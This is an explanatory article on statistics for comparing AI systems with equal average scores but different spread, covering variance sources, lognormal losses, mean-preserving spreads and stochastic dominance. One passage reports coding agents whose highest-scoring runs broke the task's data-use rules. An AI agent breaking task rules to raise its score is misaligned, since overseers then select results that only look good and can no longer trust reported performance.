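# Comparing AI systems that have the same average performance but different spread

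## What is being compared, and where the spread comes from

Evaluations of AI systems usually produce one number, the average result over a set of tasks. Two systems with the same average can differ in spread, which is how far their individual results lie from that average. Spread affects how often a system does very well and how often it fails badly or does serious harm.

Suppose a software company tries two coding systems on 1,000 bug reports and grades each repair from 0 to 100. Both systems average 70. System A gets 70 on every report, with repairs that work but are clumsy. System B gets 100 on 700 reports and 0 on the other 300.

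A customer whose engineers read every repair before using it would probably choose B, because they can throw away the 300 useless repairs and keep the 700 perfect ones, though the reading takes some time. An insurer covering a firm that runs the system with nobody watching would choose A, because every zero is a possible claim and A has none. A safety evaluator would worry about whether the same skill could help an attacker, since repairing a security flaw and exploiting it take much the same knowledge. That depends on whether any result comes close to perfect, and B's often do, so the evaluator would also prefer A.

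*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studies agents, which are language models that work through a task with tools. It argues that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. Its safety measure multiplies the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the expected severity of the breach, which is close to how an insurer calculates expected losses. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* also treats safety in terms of probability, in this case the probability that a system behaves catastrophically on an input from a given population of inputs. Training usually aims at good average performance, and the Center is concerned that this can leave the probability of catastrophic behavior uncontrolled. If that probability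 is one in a million, a trial on 1,000 bug reports will almost certainly not reveal the behavior.

### Distributions, averages and tails

The *distribution* of a system's results is which results occur and how often. A always scores 70, while B scores 100 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. The other terms here are ways of reducing a distribution to fewer numbers, and each loses some information.

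The *mean* is the sum of the results divided by their number. The *median* is the middle result when they are sorted. A and B have the same mean, but A's median is 70 and B's is 100, so a claim that two systems are "equal on average" is ambiguous unless the speaker specifies which average.

StatsRef's *Measures of spread* defines *variance* as the mean squared deviation of the observations from the mean. The square root of the variance, the *standard deviation*, is in the same units as the results. A's standard deviation is zero and B's is about 46 points. Squaring the deviations gives a lot of weight to results far from the mean. It also removes the sign, so the variance does not distinguish surprising successes from surprising failures.

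A *quantile* is the value below which a stated share of the results falls, and a percentile is a quantile with that share expressed as a percentage. In the textbook chapter *Computing the variation*, the 12th percentile separates the smallest 12% of the data from the rest. The 10th percentile is 70 for A and 0 for B. A *tail* is the extreme lower or upper part of a distribution, and the analyst chooses where it begins.

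Some measures of spread barely reflect the tails. The interquartile range, the 75th percentile minus the 25th, measures variability near the centre, according to the statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute. If B had failed on 10 reports instead of 300, its interquartile range would be zero, the same as A's, even though the insurer would still have ten claims to pay.

The comparison also depends on whether larger outcomes are better or worse. An outcome is a *score* if larger is better, such as the grade of a repair, and a *loss* if larger is worse, such as the money a company pays out after a faulty repair. The bad results are in the lower tail of a score and the upper tail of a loss. Negating a score turns it into a loss, so the mathematics is the same for both, but it is easy to get the ranking backwards by applying a rule for one to the other.

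### Five things over which results vary

"B has more spread than A" is incomplete because it leaves out what the results vary over. In the example, they varied over tasks, but an AI system's results also vary over repeated runs of one task, the queries users send, domains, and training runs of the same recipe.

Differences in task difficulty sometimes account for nearly all the spread. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra, at a low reasoning setting, attempted 50 tasks on a desktop computer five times each. It earned full credit in all five runs on 42 tasks and in none of the runs on six. On the other two tasks, it earned full credit in some runs but not others.

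Repeated runs of one task can differ because language models pick each word partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. At temperature 0 the choice should in theory be deterministic, but *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports measurable variation between runs even there, caused by the software that runs the model and the environment the agent works in. A steady overall score is poor evidence that this variation is small. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of the mid-range model GLM-5.1 had a mean score of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of only 0.94, but 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others. The amount of variation also depends on the system. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that the share of tasks with varying results ranged from 18% for one model to 46% for another on the same 50 tasks.

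User queries vary more than benchmark tasks. A benchmark fixes the wording of each task, but in an example from Rabanser and colleagues, one customer types "cancel my subscription" and another types "end my plan". The researchers had a language model rewrite each task's instructions in five equivalent ways, and the systems they tested differed substantially in how well they handled the rewording. Real queries also vary in content, and a widely used system may receive millions of them, including kinds that no tester thought of. The Alignment Research Center's probability of catastrophe is defined over a population like this one, so it depends heavily on which population is chosen.

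A domain is a whole field of work, such as customer service or medicine. The same Princeton group tested its models on τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service, and GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that need web browsing and file handling. Over 24 months of model releases, the group's overall reliability measure rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. An average of the two would understate the improvement on τ-bench and overstate it on GAIA.

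Training runs are the source of spread that buyers are least likely to see. Training a model twice on the same data, by the same recipe, produces two different models, because training involves random choices that depend on a starting number, the *seed*. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the early language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, all of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. A harder test included recognising that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", and accuracy on that kind of sentence ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) reports a similar result for a very small Turkish language model. Versions trained from two seeds scored 80.2 and 81.2 on helpfulness but failed 30 and 59 times on another of the developers'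 checks.

The average over training runs can be misleading. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models on addition and tested them on longer sums than they had seen. At many model sizes, runs with different seeds fell into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group, so their mean may be a score that few of the models have.

A system's spread can come entirely from one of these sources. Two imaginary systems, C and D, each attempt ten tasks, six in coding and four in customer service. C always solves the coding tasks and never solves the customer service tasks. D has a 60% chance of solving each task, independently on every attempt.

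| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Success rate by task | 100% on six, 0% on four | 60% on each |
| Two runs of the same task | always agree | disagree 48% of the time |
| Tasks solved in one pass through all ten | always 6 | 4 to 8 in about nine passes out of ten |
| Success rate by domain | 100% in coding, 0% in customer service | 60% in both |

If one counts a success as 1 and a failure as 0, C and D even have the same total variance. For pass-or-fail results with mean $p$ the variance is always $p(1-p)$, here 0.24. The systems differ in where the variance comes from. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits it with a standard identity, the law of total variance. Write $A(x,\epsilon)$ for the result on question $x$ when the random choices during answering are $\epsilon$. Then

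$$\operatorname{Var}[A] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\operatorname{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big].$$

The term $\operatorname{Var}_x[\operatorname{E}_\epsilon[A]]$ is the variance between questions, calculated from the average of the repeated answers to each question. The term $\operatorname{E}_x[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]]$ is the variance between repeated answers to one question, averaged over the questions. For C, the first term is 0.24 and the second is 0, and for D the values are reversed.

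Rabanser and colleagues consider a system like C far more manageable than one like D, because C's failures form a fixed set that an operator can learn and guard against. That seems right for a system that runs unattended. It is less clearly right when a user can recognise a success and try again, because D will eventually solve all ten tasks, while C will never solve the last four.

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in small grid worlds, extends the split to training runs. It treats each result as an overall mean plus four random effects: the training seed, the map, the interaction of the two (which maps are harder depends on the seed) and evaluation noise. If every system plays on the same fixed set of maps, the difficulty of those maps cancels out of the comparison, but it matters again for any claim about new maps. Which sources of spread to include therefore depends on what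 the conclusion is meant to cover.

### When a wide spread is welcome

When a system's results spread further from an unchanged average, results far above and far below it both become more likely. Whether that is good depends on who can use the best results and who is harmed by the worst. Brainstorming needs variety, so an agent that produced the same ideas every time would be of little use. A narrow spread can also be a disadvantage if a job needs a grade of 80, because system A always scores 70 and can never do it.

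*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured how much a team gains on one task by keeping the best of several runs. Coding agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each of six agent-model pairings made 52 runs. In the median pairing, the standard deviation between runs was 0.0107, more than the spread of 0.0095 between the six pairings' averages. A team that made three attempts and kept the best one that obeyed the task's rules got a median score 0.0081 higher than a team that made one attempt. This gain came from the spread between runs, with no improvement in the agents' average score.

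Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on the use of data, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Without them, the best score drops from 0.8293 to 0.7695. Someone who kept the highest-scoring run would have picked one that broke the rules, so a gain from the upper tail depends on being able to tell a good result from one that only scores well.

In tests of dangerous capabilities, such as how far a model gets in breaking into a computer network, a high score is bad for the public, so the score works as a loss. If results vary widely between runs, a low average is only limited reassurance, because an attacker who can repeat the attempt and see when it has worked may need only one result from the upper tail.

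### The lognormal distribution

Grades and success rates have a maximum, but money lost, records exposed and hours of work have no upper limit that matters in practice. These quantities cannot fall below zero, and they are often the product of several factors. For example, if an agent applies a wrong refund rule, the loss is the number of refunds per hour, times the hours until somebody notices, times the average overpayment.

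The usual first model for such a quantity is the *lognormal distribution*. A positive quantity $X$ is lognormal when its natural logarithm follows a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve:

$$\ln X \sim N(\mu, \sigma^2).$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of $\ln X$ and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. The median of $X$ is $e^{\mu}$. On the original scale, the spread is a multiplicative factor, $e^{\sigma}$, and about 68% of values lie between the median divided by this factor and the median multiplied by it. With $\sigma = 0.69$ the factor is about two, so roughly two thirds of the values lie between half the median and double it.

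This model is used because a product of many independent positive factors is approximately lognormal. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and by the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent contributions, none of which dominates, is approximately normal. The University of Texas at Austin handout *Lognormal Distribution* gives the example of a pollutant's concentration after successive dilutions. A lognormal distribution is lopsided, with a few large values that pull the mean above the median. In a lognormal sample that NIST uses as an illustration, the mean is 1.677 and the median is 0.989.

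The argument needs many independent factors, so its application to the refund example is doubtful. The example has only three factors, and they may not be independent, because a busy hour with many refunds may also be an hour when nobody is checking. A lognormal distribution also can't include cases with no loss, because a lognormal quantity is never exactly zero, so an analyst has to model the chance of any loss separately from its size. Some losses have an even heavier upper tail than the lognormal, and a good fit to the ordinary cases is weak evidence about that tail.

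## Equal means and equal medians are different conditions

In a symmetric distribution such as the normal, the mean and median are equal, so matching two systems on one also matches them on the other. This is not true of lognormal distributions with different σ. If two such systems have the same median, the one with the larger σ has the larger mean, and if they have the same mean, the one with the larger σ has the smaller median.

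The economic theory of risk usually holds the mean fixed, and its basic concept for doing so is the mean-preserving spread.

### Mean-preserving spreads

Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, asked when one random quantity $Y$ is more variable than another, $X$. They considered four answers:

1. $Y$ has the same distribution as $X$ plus noise, meaning a random amount that averages zero whatever value $X$ has taken.
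2. Every risk-averse chooser prefers $X$ to $Y$. A risk-averse chooser has a concave utility function, so each extra point is worth no more than the one before.
3. $Y$ has more probability in its tails, because some has moved outward from the middle in both directions and left the mean unchanged. This change is a *mean-preserving spread*.
4. $Y$ has a larger variance.

The main result of Rothschild and Stiglitz's "Increasing Risk: I. A Definition" is that three conditions are equivalent when two distributions have the same mean: the second is the first with noise added, every risk-averse chooser prefers the first to the second, and the second can be made from the first by moving probability outward from the center. Larger variance in the second distribution is a different condition.

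Systems A and B from the bug-report example meet the shared condition. A always scores 70. Adding a random amount that is +30 with probability 0.7 and −70 with probability 0.3, which averages zero, gives B's distribution of 100s and 0s. So a risk-averse chooser who must accept the resulting grade prefers A. The customer whose engineers read every repair doesn't contradict this, because a useless repair is only slightly worse for that customer than a mediocre one, so the value of a repair to them is not a concave function of its grade.

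To prove the equivalence, Rothschild and Stiglitz put outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1 and write $F$ and $G$ for the cumulative distribution functions of $X$ and $Y$, which give the probability of a result at or below each value. They then define

$$T(y) = \int_0^y \big[G(x) - F(x)\big]\,dx.$$

This is how much further $Y$ falls below a target $y$ than $X$ does, on average, counting results above the target as zero. Outward moves lead from $X$ to $Y$ when $T(y) \ge 0$ for every target and $T(1) = 0$, which makes the means equal. (For A and B, on the 0–100 scale, $T$ rises to 21 at a grade of 70 and is back at 0 at 100.)

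The argument then shows that each condition implies the next, and that the last implies the first. If $Y$ is $X$ plus noise, the noise turns each certain result into a gamble with the same average, and a chooser with a concave utility function never prefers such a gamble to the certain result. So every risk-averse chooser likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$. One such chooser cares only about how far results fall below a target $y$, and that chooser's preference implies $T(y) \ge 0$. Since this works for any target, the condition on $T$ follows. Finally, each outward move adds noise, because it replaces a middling value with a gamble that averages to that value.

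The 1970 proof had a mistake in the step about outward moves. Under the original definition, a move takes probability from two different central values and sends one share down and the other up. A single such move can't turn A into B, because A has only one value to take from. Abe (2024), in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*, recounts that other economists found the error in the 1990s, but that their repairs also failed. The theorem holds if a move may take probability from one value and send it both ways, and Abe constructs the sequence of moves directly.

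Variance ranks every pair of distributions with equal means, while the mean-preserving spread leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose system E scores 100 on half the bug reports and 40 on the other half, and system F scores 80 on seven eighths of them and 0 on the rest. Both average 70, but E has the larger variance, 900 against 700. A customer who benefits from higher scores only up to 40 prefers E, because E's scores capped at 40 average 40 and F's average 35. A customer who benefits up to 80 prefers F, because F's scores capped at 80 average 70 and E's average 60. Both customers are risk-averse and they disagree, so neither system is a mean-preserving spread of the other.

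### Two lognormal systems

Suppose two AI systems sometimes make mistakes that cost their owner money, and let $X$ be the cost of one mistake in thousands of dollars. $X$ is lognormal for both systems, with σ = 0.5 for the narrow system and σ = 1.5 for the wide system.

The median of each cost is $e^{\mu}$, whatever σ is. To find the mean, write $X = e^{\mu + \sigma Z}$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable with density $\varphi$, and complete the square in the exponent:

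$$\operatorname{E}[X] = e^{\mu}\int e^{\sigma z}\varphi(z)\,dz = e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}\int \varphi(z-\sigma)\,dz = e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}.$$

The last integral is 1 because it is the total probability of a normal distribution centred at σ. The mean is therefore the median times $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, a factor that depends only on σ and grows with it. The factor is 1.13 for the narrow system and 3.08 for the wide one, so the wide system has the higher mean when the medians are equal and the lower median when the means are equal.

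The probability that an incident costs more than a threshold $t$ is

$$P(X > t) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln t - \mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The table applies these formulas to both ways of making the systems "equal on average".

| | Equal medians: narrow | Equal medians: wide | Equal means: narrow | Equal means: wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
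| Median | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Mean | 1.13 | 3.08 | 1 | 1 |
| P(X > 0.5) | 91.7% | 67.8% | 87.2% | 38.7% |
| P(X > 1) | 50% | 50% | 40.1% | 22.7% |
| P(X > 2) | 8.3% | 32.2% | 5.1% | 11.3% |
| P(X > 5) | 0.06% | 14.2% | 0.03% | 3.4% |
| P(X > 10) | 2 in a million | 6.2% | 6 in ten million | 1.1% |

With equal medians, the middle incident costs $1,000 under either system. But a thousand incidents cost $1.13 million on average with the narrow system and $3.08 million with the wide one. The wide system is worse because its costs are both more spread out and higher on average. Even an owner with no aversion to risk would pay more with it, so risk doesn't explain the whole difference.

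When two systems have equal means, their expected costs are the same, but the wide system looks cheaper most of the time because about 77% of its incidents cost less than the $1,000 average. The 1.1% of incidents that cost more than $10,000 make up about 22% of its total cost. A trial of 20 incidents has roughly an 80% chance of including none of these, and trials that miss them average about $790 per incident. An evaluator who uses a small sample to match two systems on their means may therefore match them on a value below the wide system's true mean.

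In the equal-means case, the wide system is a mean-preserving spread of the narrow one. Multiplying the narrow system's cost by an independent lognormal factor with μ = −1 and σ = √2 gives the wide system's distribution. The factor has a mean of 1, so it leaves the average unchanged whatever the original cost was. Variances add on the log scale, so the narrow system's 0.25 becomes 0.25 + 2 = 2.25, which is the wide system's 1.5². The factor is below 1 about three-quarters of the time, which lowers the median.

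Rothschild and Stiglitz proved their theorem only for outcomes within a bounded interval, which excludes lognormal distributions. But Côté, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Martingale representations without finite or well-defined mean*, note that a 1965 theorem by Volker Strassen establishes the equivalence between noise and risk-averse preference for all distributions with finite means. This includes every lognormal distribution but excludes some power-law distributions.

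### Where the curves cross

In both halves of the table, the narrow system is more likely to exceed low thresholds and the wide system is more likely to exceed high ones. Somewhere in between, the probabilities are equal. Give the narrow system the subscript 1 and the wide system the subscript 2. The two exceedance probabilities agree at $x$ when $x$ is the same number of log-scale standard deviations from each median:

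$$\frac{\ln x - \mu_1}{\sigma_1} = \frac{\ln x - \mu_2}{\sigma_2}.$$

This is a linear equation in $\ln x$, so if the two values of σ differ there is exactly one solution:

$$\ln x = \frac{\mu_1\sigma_2 - \mu_2\sigma_1}{\sigma_2 - \sigma_1}.$$

When the medians are equal, $\mu_1 = \mu_2$ and the curves cross at the median. When both means are 1, $\mu_i = -\sigma_i^2/2$, and the formula reduces to $\ln x = \sigma_1\sigma_2/2$. In the example, $\ln x = 0.375$, so the curves cross at $x = e^{0.375}$, about 1.455, which each system exceeds in 15.9% of incidents.

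As the threshold rises, the left-hand side of the equation grows faster than the right because it is divided by the smaller σ. The wide system therefore exceeds thresholds above the crossing more often, and the narrow system exceeds those below it more often. *Stochastic dominance with parametric distributions* (Seth and Yalonetzky, 2014) proves more generally that one lognormal can be ahead of another at every threshold only if their σ values are equal.

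With equal means, the crossing is above the mean, so the narrow system can exceed a limit set above the average cost more often than the wide system does. For example, if the owner's budget allows $1,200 per incident, the narrow system exceeds it in 27% of incidents and the wide one in 19%.

As σ grows while the mean stays at 1, the chance of exceeding 10 peaks at 1.6%, when σ is $\sqrt{2\ln 10}$, or about 2.15, and falls to 0.5% by σ = 4. It falls because the mean is increasingly concentrated in incidents so rare and so large that fewer of them pass 10. With equal medians, more spread always raises the probability of exceeding any fixed threshold above the median, but with equal means, whether more spread leads to more disasters depends on the threshold.

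*Four notions of mean preserving increase in risk* (Chateauneuf, Cohen and Meilijson, 2004) reviews a result that also holds outside the lognormal family. If two distributions have equal means and their cumulative distribution functions cross once, the one with more probability in both tails is riskier in the sense of Rothschild and Stiglitz. The converse fails, because two successive mean-preserving spreads can produce curves that cross several times.

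### Spread depends on the scale

Taking logarithms of the costs doesn't change which result is the median or which incidents are above a threshold. As Chateauneuf and colleagues point out, a single crossing is also preserved under any change of scale that keeps the outcomes in order. Comparisons of means, however, can change. In the equal-means example, the averages of $\ln X$ are −0.125 and −1.125. In the equal-medians example both are zero, so the wide system is a mean-preserving spread of the narrow one in log-dollars but not in dollars. An evaluator who averages the logarithms of lognormal costs is in effect comparing medians.

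Even which system varies more can depend on how they are compared. On the log scale, the distance between any two percentiles is three times as large for the wide system as for the narrow one. In dollars, with equal means, the distance from the 10th to the 30th percentile is $214 for the narrow system and only $100 for the wide one, because the wide system's cheap incidents are bunched near zero. Among those incidents alone, the narrow system looks more variable.

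Outside the lognormal family, a mean-preserving spread can also look like a reduction in risk on the log scale. Suppose 90% of a system's incidents cost $1 and the other 10% cost $100. After an update, half of the expensive incidents cost $10 and the other half cost $190. The average is still $10.90, and the update is a mean-preserving spread, so every risk-averse owner would prefer the old version. The standard deviation in dollars rises from about 30 to 41, but the standard deviation of the logarithms falls from 1.38 to 1.22, because the logarithm gives more weight to the drop from $100 to $10 than to the rise from $100 to $190. Economists know this problem from the study of income inequality, where Foster and Ok (1999), in *Lorenz Dominance and the Variance of Logarithms*, compared the variance of log incomes with a standard criterion for ranking distributions by inequality. The reversal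 cannot happen between two lognormals with equal means, so σ ranks their riskiness correctly, but only if the lognormal model holds.

Scores with a maximum need a different scale. Percent correct cannot be lognormal, because a lognormal distribution gives some probability to values above any limit. For example, a lognormal with a median of 70 and σ = 0.5 puts about 24% of scores above 100. A common alternative for a success rate $p$ between 0 and 1 is its *log-odds*, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value and so can in principle follow a normal distribution.

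Log-odds stretch differences near 0% and 100%, which can also reverse a comparison. Suppose systems G and H each work in ten domains and average 90%. G succeeds 92% of the time in nine domains and 72% in the tenth. H succeeds 89% of the time in nine domains and 99% in the tenth. G looks more variable in percentage points, with a standard deviation between domains of 6 against H's 3, but H looks more variable in log-odds, with 0.75 against G's 0.45. H's larger figure comes from one domain in which it is unusually good, which is little reason for concern to an owner who pays the same amount for every failure. Percentage points are the better scale for that owner because the total cost is proportional to the failure rate. Log-odds would make more sense for someone who cares about ratios between failure rates, since H fails eleven times as often in its other domains as in its best one.

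The log-odds scale also fails at success rates of 0% and 100%. System C, which always solved the coding tasks and never solved the customer service tasks, has no finite log-odds in either domain. Analysts often avoid this by adding a small constant to the counts of successes and failures, but the measured spread then depends partly on their choice of constant.

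## Ranking whole distributions by stochastic dominance

Stochastic dominance can compare systems with different means, while mean-preserving spreads apply only when the means are equal. One system dominates another if everyone in some broad class of choosers likes it at least as much, so an evaluator can use the ranking without knowing each person's exact preferences. If choosers in the class disagree about which system is better, neither dominates and the two are left unranked.

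### First- and second-order dominance

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the scores of two systems, with cumulative distribution functions $F_X$ and $F_Y$. The first system has *first-order dominance* over the second if

$$F_X(\eta) \le F_Y(\eta) \quad \text{for every score } \eta,$$

so that it is never more likely to end up at or below a given score. In terms of quantiles, with $Q_X(p)$ for the first system's quantile at share $p$, the same condition is $Q_X(p) \ge Q_Y(p)$ for every $p$. One can picture this by sorting each system's results from worst to best and comparing them in pairs: the first system dominates if it never has the lower result in a pair. Everyone who prefers higher scores then likes it at least as much, including people who enjoy risk.

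System B scored 100 on 700 bug reports and 0 on 300. Suppose its developers improve it so that 100 of the zeros become 50s. The improved version has first-order dominance over the old one. But neither version dominates system A, which always scores 70, or is dominated by it, because both versions have a lower 10th percentile than A and a higher median.

First-order dominance can't separate two different distributions with equal finite means. The difference between the means is the average difference between the quantiles:

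$$\operatorname{E}[X] - \operatorname{E}[Y] = \int_0^1 \big[Q_X(p) - Q_Y(p)\big]\,dp.$$

If the first system dominates, the integrand is never negative. If the means are also equal, the integral is zero, so the integrand must be zero at almost every $p$. Because quantile functions are continuous from the left, the integrand is then zero at every $p$, and the two distributions are the same. Ranking systems with equal means and different spread therefore requires an assumption about the choosers' attitude to risk.

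*Second-order dominance* assumes that they dislike it. The condition is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\eta} F_X(x)\,dx \le \int_{-\infty}^{\eta} F_Y(x)\,dx \quad \text{for every } \eta.$$

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Expectations*, write the left-hand integral as $\operatorname{E}(\eta - X)_+$, the average shortfall below a target $\eta$, where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The quantile version is $\int_0^p Q_X \ge \int_0^p Q_Y$ for every $p$, which compares the totals of the worst 1% of results, the worst 2%, and so on up to 100%. If this holds, everyone who wants higher scores and dislikes risk likes the first system at least as much as the second.

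Setting $p = 1$ shows that a dominant system's mean must be at least as high as the other's. Its lowest possible score must also be at least as high, because otherwise its shortfall would be larger for targets just above its own minimum. When the means are equal, second-order dominance is the condition $T(y) \ge 0$ from the Rothschild–Stiglitz theorem, so A dominates the original B.

Neither A nor the improved B dominates the other, because B now has the higher average, 75, but still scores 0 on 200 reports. Someone who is paid per point would choose B. Someone who gains nothing from points above 70 would choose A, because B's scores average 54 when capped at 70. Both people satisfy the assumptions, so stochastic dominance no longer ranks the two systems, as it did before B improved.

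For this reason, Cen and colleagues describe dominance as a partial order, one that leaves some pairs unranked. They wanted to use dominance to train models, but a model that dominates all others may not exist. They therefore search for a model that no other dominates, which is a much weaker guarantee.

### Losses and the increasing convex order

To apply second-order dominance to a loss $L$, one can treat $-L$ as the score. The shortfall of $-L$ below a target $-t$ is the excess of $L$ over $t$, so system 1 is better than system 2 for every risk-averse bearer of the loss if

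$$\operatorname{E}(L_1 - t)_+ \le \operatorname{E}(L_2 - t)_+ \quad \text{for every } t.$$

This is the *increasing convex order*, and $L_1$ is the smaller loss in that order. It is called increasing and convex because it covers bearers whose distress rises with the loss, and rises faster as the loss grows. If an insurance policy has a deductible of $t$ dollars per incident, $\operatorname{E}(L - t)_+$ is the insurer's average payment. So the order holds if system 1 would cost the insurer no more than system 2 at every deductible.

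When two systems have equal means, the ranking is the same whether the quantity is a score or a loss. For any number $t$, $(L-t)_+ - (t-L)_+ = L - t$, so the expected excess over $t$ minus the expected shortfall below $t$ equals the mean minus $t$, which is the same for both systems. The system with the smaller expected excesses therefore also has the smaller expected shortfalls. When the means differ, it may not, as with lognormals that have equal medians.

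When two lognormals have equal means, the wider one is a mean-preserving spread of the narrower, so the narrower has second-order dominance, both as a score and as a loss. Changing the mean while σ stays fixed multiplies every quantile by the same factor, which is a first-order change. Therefore, a lognormal score dominates another in the second order if its σ is no larger and its mean is no smaller, and a lognormal loss dominates another in the second order if neither its σ nor its mean is larger. These conditions are also necessary, because the distribution with the larger σ has lower quantiles at the very bottom and higher ones at the very top.

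For a lognormal loss with mean $m$ and log-scale spread $\sigma$, the expected excess over a positive threshold is

$$\operatorname{E}(L-t)_+ = m\,\Phi(d) - t\,\Phi(d-\sigma), \qquad d = \frac{\ln(m/t)}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma}{2}.$$

The table shows the insurer's average payment per incident, calculated with this formula, for the systems with σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.5.

| Deductible | Equal medians: narrow | Equal medians: wide | Equal means: narrow | Equal means: wide |
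|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,133 | $3,080 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 | $284 | $2,374 | $197 | $547 |
| $2,000 | $47 | $1,975 | $26 | $388 |
| $5,000 | $0.49 | $1,341 | $0.19 | $203 |
| $10,000 | under 1 cent | $873 | under 1 cent | $105 |

With equal medians, the wide system is worse at every deductible, so every risk-averse bearer of the cost would avoid it.

Now suppose the same numbers are hours of work saved per task, so larger is better. With equal medians, the narrow system has a smaller σ but also a smaller mean, so neither system dominates. A firm that adds up the hours saved over many tasks prefers the wide system, which saves an average of 3.08 hours per task, compared with 1.13 for the narrow one. A user who can use at most one saved hour per task prefers the narrow system, which gives an average of 0.85 usable hours, compared with 0.71 for the wide one.

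### Almost-dominance

Exact dominance often fails to rank two systems even when the choice between them is obvious. For example, a system that scores 100 on 9,999 reports out of 10,000 and 69 on the last one does not dominate system A in either order, because one result is below 70. Müller and Wiesel (2026) point out in *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport* that the same thing happens whenever a fixed benchmark is compared with something that has any chance of falling below it.

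Moshe Leshno and Haim Levy proposed a remedy in 2002, which was to allow small violations. Their *violation ratio* for the claim that $X$ dominates $Y$ is the area between the two quantile curves where the claim is false, divided by the whole area between them:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(Q_Y(p)-Q_X(p)\big)_+\,dp}{\int_0^1 \big|Q_X(p)-Q_Y(p)\big|\,dp}.$$

A ratio of 0 means exact first-order dominance of $X$, and a ratio of 1 means dominance the other way. For the system with a single 69, the ratio is about three in a million. The threshold that an evaluator sets for ε excludes choosers who value a point much more in one part of the scale than in another. In the example, a chooser would prefer A only if the point between 69 and 70 were worth about 300,000 times as much to them as a point above 70.

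This relaxation does not help when the means are equal. Müller and Wiesel note that the difference between the means is the area where $X$ is ahead minus the area where $Y$ is ahead. If the means are equal, the two areas are therefore equal, and the ratio is exactly one half in both directions. With any threshold below one half, only a system with a higher mean can almost-dominate the other.

Another reason to relax dominance is that no finite sample can rule out a tiny violation somewhere in the tails. *An optimal transportation approach for assessing almost stochastic order* (del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán, 2017) cites a result about tests that wrongly declare dominance with probability at most α. No such test has more power than one that ignores the data and declares dominance at random with probability α. An evaluator can, however, test whether the violation is smaller than a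 stated size.

Del Barrio and colleagues square the differences between quantiles in both the numerator and denominator of the violation ratio. One of their simulations compared a standard normal distribution with a normal that had a higher mean and a standard deviation of 1.5, giving a true ratio of 0.01. With 1,000 observations from each distribution, their test established that the ratio was below 0.05 in 93% of trials. When the second distribution had a standard deviation of 1.1 and a mean close enough to the first to keep the ratio at 0.01, the test established this in only 10% of trials with 1,000 observations and 49% with 5,000. So a small violation ratio can still be hard to establish if the two systems are similar.

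Squaring gives more weight to large gaps. For the two lognormals with equal means, treated as scores, the squared ratio for the wide system's dominance is about 0.03, because the largest gaps are in the upper tail, where the wide system is ahead. An evaluator using a threshold of 0.05 would call the wide system almost dominant, although every risk-averse chooser prefers the narrow one. For A and B, the squared ratio favours the steady system, A, whose dominance has a ratio of 0.3, because B's failures are further from 70 than its successes. When means are equal, the squared first-order ratio therefore reflects which tail is longer rather than which system is riskier.

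Müller and Wiesel also object that thresholds on squared ratios need not be transitive. The four imaginary systems below each have three equally common scores.

| System | Lowest third of results | Middle third | Highest third | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 40 | 80 | 93 | 71 |
| K | 50 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| M | 60 | 67 | 80 | 69 |
| N | 50 | 75 | 80 | 68.3 |

With a threshold of 0.4, J almost-dominates K, because the squared ratio is 100/(100 + 169), or 0.37. K almost-dominates M with the same ratio. But the ratio for J over M is 0.54, so J does not almost-dominate M, and M is slightly closer to dominating J. J's 10-point shortfall against K and K's 10-point shortfall against M fall in the same third, so J is 20 points short of M there, which counts four times as much as 10 points after squaring. The advantages fall in different thirds, so their squared total only doubles. Leshno and Levy's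 unsquared ratio avoids this problem because it is 0.43 for all three pairs.

### Dominance tests on language models

In *Deep Dominance* (2019), Rotem Dror, Segev Shlomov and Roi Reichart introduced almost-dominance as a significance test for comparing deep neural models. Dennis Ulmer and colleagues released a software package for it in 2022. Both used the first-order version. In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2024), Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues objected that this version doesn't properly assess the lower tail, which matters most when the score measures something like safety. They added a second-order test, whose violation ratio replaces each quantile with the running total of the quantiles up to that point.

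The first- and second-order violation ratios can give quite different impressions of the same pair of distributions. Nitsure and colleagues compared a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 2 against one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The violation ratio for the wider distribution dominating was 0.2 at first order and 0.45 at second order. The two ratios are on different scales, but the second-order ratio is much closer to a tie.

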